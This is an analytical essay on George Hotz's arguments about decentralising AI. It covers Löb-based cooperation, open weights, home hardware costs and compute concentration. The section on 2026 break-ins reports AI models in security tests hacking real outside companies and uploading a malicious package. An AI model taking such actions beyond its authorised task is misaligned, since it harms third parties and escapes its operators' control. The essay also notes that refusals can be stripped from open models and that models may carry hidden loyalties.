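Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", the system can also prove S. Here S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it, establish that the other was going to cooperate, and cooperate too, which would make S true. This reasoning can be carried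 out within the system, so by Löb's theorem the system can prove S. Both programs find that proof, cooperate, and get 3 each.

As long as the logic is sound, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself. FairBots belong to a wider family called modal agents, programs whose choices depend on what they can prove about each other. The family is named after modal logic, which the paper uses to work out what these agents will do.

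geohot objected that this works for modal agents but not for programs in general, and that future AIs will be "inscrutable weight matrices", about which nobody can prove such things. The original programs also have unlimited time to look for proofs. Andrew Critch dealt with part of that in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), where he proved a version for programs with a limited search, but nobody has done the same for a network with billions of weights.

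Hotz's other objection draws on his experience as a hacker. He wrote that if he were negotiating with someone, the last thing he would do is hand over his source code. An AI might keep its own workings secret by writing a short, readable program to bargain on its behalf. Inscrutable models can already write formal proofs that a computer checks, so they could write such a program, but the other side would still have to trust the AI to honour whatever the program agreed to. Special chips could verify what an AI was running, as they do in phones, but only if both sides trusted their manufacturer.

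An AI may not need a proof, though. Suppose it expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability p. Its average payoffs are then

cooperate: 3p

defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

and cooperating pays better once p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational player should reason like this, since its choice may have no effect on the other's. If AIs do, copies of the same model would find it easiest to cooperate, which is awkward for Hotz, because giving an AI to everybody could in practice mean giving everybody a copy of one of a few models.

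AIs that shared a planet would also meet more than once. If each permanently stopped cooperating with any that cheated, these payoffs would favour cooperation whenever the chance of another round was at least one half. The one-shot game still describes a betrayal that destroys its victim, the kind a superintelligence would fear most. Even so, 99% looks much too high.

Even if Hotz had won this argument, he would not have been safe. Yudkowsky compared hoping to play superintelligences off against one another to hoping for a perpetual motion machine. He argued that if no part of the system wants people to flourish, no arrangement of the parts will make it happen. That goes a little too far, since small countries have survived between hostile empires that cared nothing for them. But those countries usually had something to offer, such as a port or a buffer, and Hotz did not say what people could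 offer AIs that surpassed them at everything.

### The break-ins of 2026

Nobody has yet seen superintelligences bargain, but AI models have done harm that no one asked for. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models. The Indian Express (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed others.

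Hotz's rule that a machine writes viruses only when a person tells it to only partly fits the Claude cases. People had set the models a hacking task, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so the models hardly resembled the rebels in Hotz's B movie. But a capable model and a careless setup were enough to cause harm, without a bad human or a machine with ambitions of its own. If everybody had such a model, there would be many more careless setups.

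## Can open models and privately owned computers spread the power?

Hotz wanted everybody to have AI, and he called open source "the only way" to fight the paperclip scenario. But he told Fridman that companies don't have to publish their weights, because the weights are their product, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He thought it would be "polite" of them to publish their architectures (the designs of their models) and any fundamental breakthroughs.

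Hotz condemned secrecy in the name of safety. His example was GPT-4, whose size OpenAI would not disclose. He claimed that it had 220 billion parameters, or individual weights, and was "a 16 way mixture model with eight sets of weights". He gave no source, saying only that everyone at OpenAI knew it was true. He called a company that hid such a number for safety reasons "just the bad guys". He made a similar complaint about GPT-2, an earlier model that OpenAI had treated as dangerous and that now looked laughable. Fridman suggested that OpenAI had been using a weak model to practise careful release, which Hotz called a charitable interpretation.

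An architecture without weights is useful only to someone who can afford to train a model. Publishing designs would spread knowledge among companies and universities, but it would give a person at home nothing to run. Hotz's remedy therefore depends on some company choosing to give its weights away. He was grateful when Meta did so with LLaMA, and said the release made the $80,000 he had lost investing in Meta the year before worth it.

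### Nvidia, the cloud and tinygrad

Hotz started tinygrad, his software for running neural networks, as a toy project to learn how they work, and then began to think about chips. Nvidia makes most of the processors that train and run AI, and he asked how long it would take a government to nationalise the company if it became a monopoly. If its chips were ten times better than all others, whoever secured the supply would have a big advantage. No government has taken Nvidia over since, but the US government decides which countries may buy its best chips, so it has some of that control without owning the company.

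Hotz did not think renting chips from a cloud company solved the problem, because his concern was "who owns the off switch". Users of Claude Mythos 5 experienced some of this problem when the model became unavailable in 2026.

Hotz thought Nvidia's rivals were failing because of their software. He said startups such as Graphcore and Groq had built good chips but terrible software for them. To support PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, a chip maker had to write and tune about 250 kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. Supporting tinygrad took only about 25.

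Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables A and B into a third, C:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik × B_kj

tinygrad has no operation for this. It stretches both tables into a cube, multiplies them cell by cell, and adds up the results along one direction. If it stored every step, two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 would fill the memory with a billion products. So it waits until the program needs the answer, then merges the steps into a single kernel that never stores the cube.

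In June 2023 this was mostly a plan. Hotz said tinygrad's speed was competitive only on Qualcomm's phone chips, where it ran comma.ai's driving model twice as fast as Qualcomm's own library. He was leaning towards AMD's graphics cards for his computer, although AMD's own demo programs crashed the machine when he ran them in a loop.

AI may now be solving the software problem in another way. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), posted on 30 November, Hotz wrote that Google's Gemini Neon was the first model to beat him at writing kernels. He had always imagined that tinygrad would search for the best kernels itself, but he concluded that the search "was just an LLM", a large language model. If a model can write good kernels for any chip, needing 25 instead of 250 matters less, and Nvidia's rivals get the help he wanted for them. But the model he is using on tinygrad is closed, and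 Google can turn it off.

### What fits in the box

The tinybox Hotz described to Fridman would cost $15,000, plug into an ordinary wall outlet and be quiet enough to keep in a room. It would have six graphics cards, almost a petaflop of compute, and memory that could deliver more than 5 terabytes a second. He wanted it to run the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, straight out of the box. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up

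65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB

and six cards with 24 GB each hold 144 GB, so the model just fits. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token the machine has to read all the weights, so the speed of the memory sets a ceiling:

5,000 GB per second ÷ 130 GB ≈ 38 tokens per second

Hotz's target of five to ten tokens a second was realistic, but it would leave the processors mostly idle. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 130 billion operations, and a petaflop is enough for more than 7,000 tokens a second. A cloud company can use that spare capacity by answering many people each time it reads the weights, while a person chatting alone at home can't. This gives the cloud a cost advantage that better software for the tinybox won't remove.

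Open models have since grown much faster than home computers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Developers often compress weights to half a byte per parameter, which lowers quality somewhat, but even then Kimi K3 needs ten times the memory that LLaMA needed uncompressed.

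| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The tinybox has changed too. In October 2026 tiny corp was selling one with four Radeon RX 9070 XT cards for $11,000, according to *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory* (Udinmwen, 2026). The cards have 16 GB of memory each, or 64 GB together, less than half of what the 2023 design offered. When people complained about the price, the company said it strongly encouraged others to compete with it.

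A month later it offered a box with four refurbished AMD data-centre chips and 768 GB of memory for $60,000. Amir (2026), in *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*, reported that it sold out in three days and that the price then rose by $29,000. One box can hold GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 needs two even when compressed, and two cost $178,000 at the higher price. In 2023 Hotz had promised the largest language model you could have in your house for $15,000. A small company can still afford the hardware to run the best open model, but most households can't. They can run smaller models, which have also improved a great deal, but they give up some of the intelligence that was supposed to protect them.

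### Who trains the model?

The tinybox was for running models that somebody else had trained. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

A one-petaflop tinybox running at full speed would take about 17 years to do that, even if it had the much larger memory that training requires.

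Whoever trains a model decides what information it can provide, what it refuses to do and which side it favors in a political argument. When you first switch on an AI on your own computer, it behaves as the company that trained it intended, although Hotz told Leahy that such an AI is aligned with you. It could also have a secret loyalty of the kind that worried Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, which would be hard to find among the model's hundreds of billions of numbers.

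Unlike renting a model, owning its weights still lets you retrain it slightly on your own examples and prevents anyone else from changing or withdrawing it. This retraining takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is roughly right that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it in the way a leading company could. They can change its style and remove its refusals, but they have to wait for the next release to get a more intelligent model.

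Hotz himself gave another reason the companies may stay ahead. He told Fridman there was something of a winner-take-all effect, because a company with many users gets the data to train its next version. Someone who runs a model at home keeps that data private, so the developers of open models learn less from their users.

### Half the world's compute

Hotz told Leahy in 2023 that he didn't want anybody to be able to carry out a "51 percent attack" on compute. The term comes from cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, where someone who controls most of the network's computing power can rewrite recent payments.

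Private buyers have little hope of owning most of the world's computing power. Hotz counted 2 zettaflops worldwide in August 2023. If that total has grown at the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, it is now about 100 zettaflops. To own half of that, private buyers would need 50 million tinyboxes of the 2023 design, at a cost of $750 billion.

The large American cloud companies own much of the world's AI compute, but they are all building more at the same time, and none is known to have more than half. That satisfies Hotz's rule, but the rule is lenient, because three companies with a third each would also satisfy it and everyone else would still be powerless.

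It also counts only hardware. Suppose a company with 10% of the world's compute discovered the tenfold better algorithm that Hotz thought possible, and kept it secret. In terms of useful work, its share would be

(10 × 10) ÷ (10 × 10 + 90) ≈ 53%

It would have its majority without buying a chip. Publishing fundamental breakthroughs is a modest measure, but it is the best protection Hotz proposed against this, because it would give the same improvement to the owners of the other 90%. However, he only called publishing polite, and a company has the strongest reasons to keep a breakthrough secret when it is large.

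### The dispute over open weights

By 2026 the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones, a gap that Astral Codex Ten says has held for several years. On some tasks the gap is barely visible. In September Anthropic's security researchers tested several models on 100 tasks that involve exploiting a flaw in a program to take control of it. According to a passage Willison quotes, GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, fully succeeded in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. According to *Weekly Tech Cocktail* (2026), Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of models that write code for websites, but its developers said it still trailed the best closed models overall.

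Hotz ran a small test in November, giving several models the first week's assignment from a university course. Only OpenAI's Astra passed all the hidden tests, and its code was a third as long as that of Kimi, GLM or Anthropic's Opus.

A six-month lead matters little if progress is slow, but it could matter a great deal if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because the leader might be much further ahead by the time an open model reached the leader's old level.

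Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter in favour of open weights in 2026. OpenAI, which Hotz had called "the bad team", signed although it keeps its strongest models closed. Signing a letter takes little effort, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open-weights models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten calls this ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, Anthropic's condition could exclude every leading open model.

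The main objection to releasing such models is that nobody can recall them. A company that finds criminals using its closed model can change it or shut it down the same day. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train the model to stop refusing requests, and keep the altered version for good. Hotz wanted a computer whose owner controls the off switch, but that control would also let a criminal keep such a model running.

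Astral Codex Ten accepts the danger but doesn't want to campaign for a ban. It argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first disasters will be small, and governments will then react strongly. Most bioterrorists are also ineffective, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small disaster as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also leave the model used in it on thousands of computers, even though it would stop new releases.

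The supply of open models is also concentrated. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the large, expensive IBM mainframes of the 1960s, to which hobbyists responded by building personal computers. That precedent is encouraging for Hotz, but the essay warns that the United States is falling behind on open weights and that closed models face growing restrictions, both bad signs for decentralisation. Since the best open models are Chinese, everyone who relies on them depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to give them away.

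### Serfs, profits and doom

Hotz has kept writing about these questions on his blog. In his March 2026 post *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism*, he blames how the leading companies are set up, not the people who run them, according to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*. This argument is better than the one he gave Fridman because it would still apply if good people got power. He called for competing families of models, affordable hardware, AI that runs on the user's own machine, and a right to inspect and modify it. Where full openness isn't practical, he would accept systems that outsiders can audit.

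AI Productivity objects that medieval serfs couldn't switch lords, whereas anyone can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in half a minute. Being able to switch does limit what one company can impose on its users, but it would help less if all the companies adopted the same restriction or a government required it.

Hotz also argues, in his July post *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026), that AI will create a great deal of value but that the leading labs "won't capture it". He links to a February 2025 post in which he made the same case. The analyst Evans (2026) gives this some support in *12 July 2026*, observing that the top labs overtake one another every month or two and that none has a lasting lead.

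This is hard to reconcile with neofeudalism. If competition is strong enough to take away the labs' profits, it should also make it hard for them to dominate their customers. Both could still be true if the companies had little power over prices but, together with governments, had a lot of power over what people may do with AI. Hotz would need to show that this is the likely outcome.

In a June post called "The Doom Justifies the Valuation", Hotz had argued that frightening stories about AI help to justify the labs' enormous valuations. Readers on Hacker News replied that Anthropic's valuation depends on its growing revenue, which export controls on its models would hurt, and that many people at the labs sincerely believe the warnings. Sincere warnings can still be good for business, including for Hotz, who warns people about the cloud and sells them computers to use instead, but these financial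 interests don't show that either side's warnings are false.

By the end of November, he wrote, AI's recent progress had made him take safety more seriously and left him "even more scared" of self-improving AI and of a singleton, a single system or group that gains control of everything. He said that because much of the world's software is very inefficient, much better software could achieve a great deal on existing chips. He thought it unlikely that anyone would gain a decisive advantage this way, but said the chance was "not 0".

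He also said he would support a pause in AI development if someone could "magically" bring one about. He feared that a real pause would centralise power, and he would rather take his chances with nature than with psychopaths. According to Eastmoney's *iPhone越狱第一人霍兹* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, he expects to have a model running on his own computer that is clearly smarter than he is within one or two years. On present trends, the companies will have something better by then.
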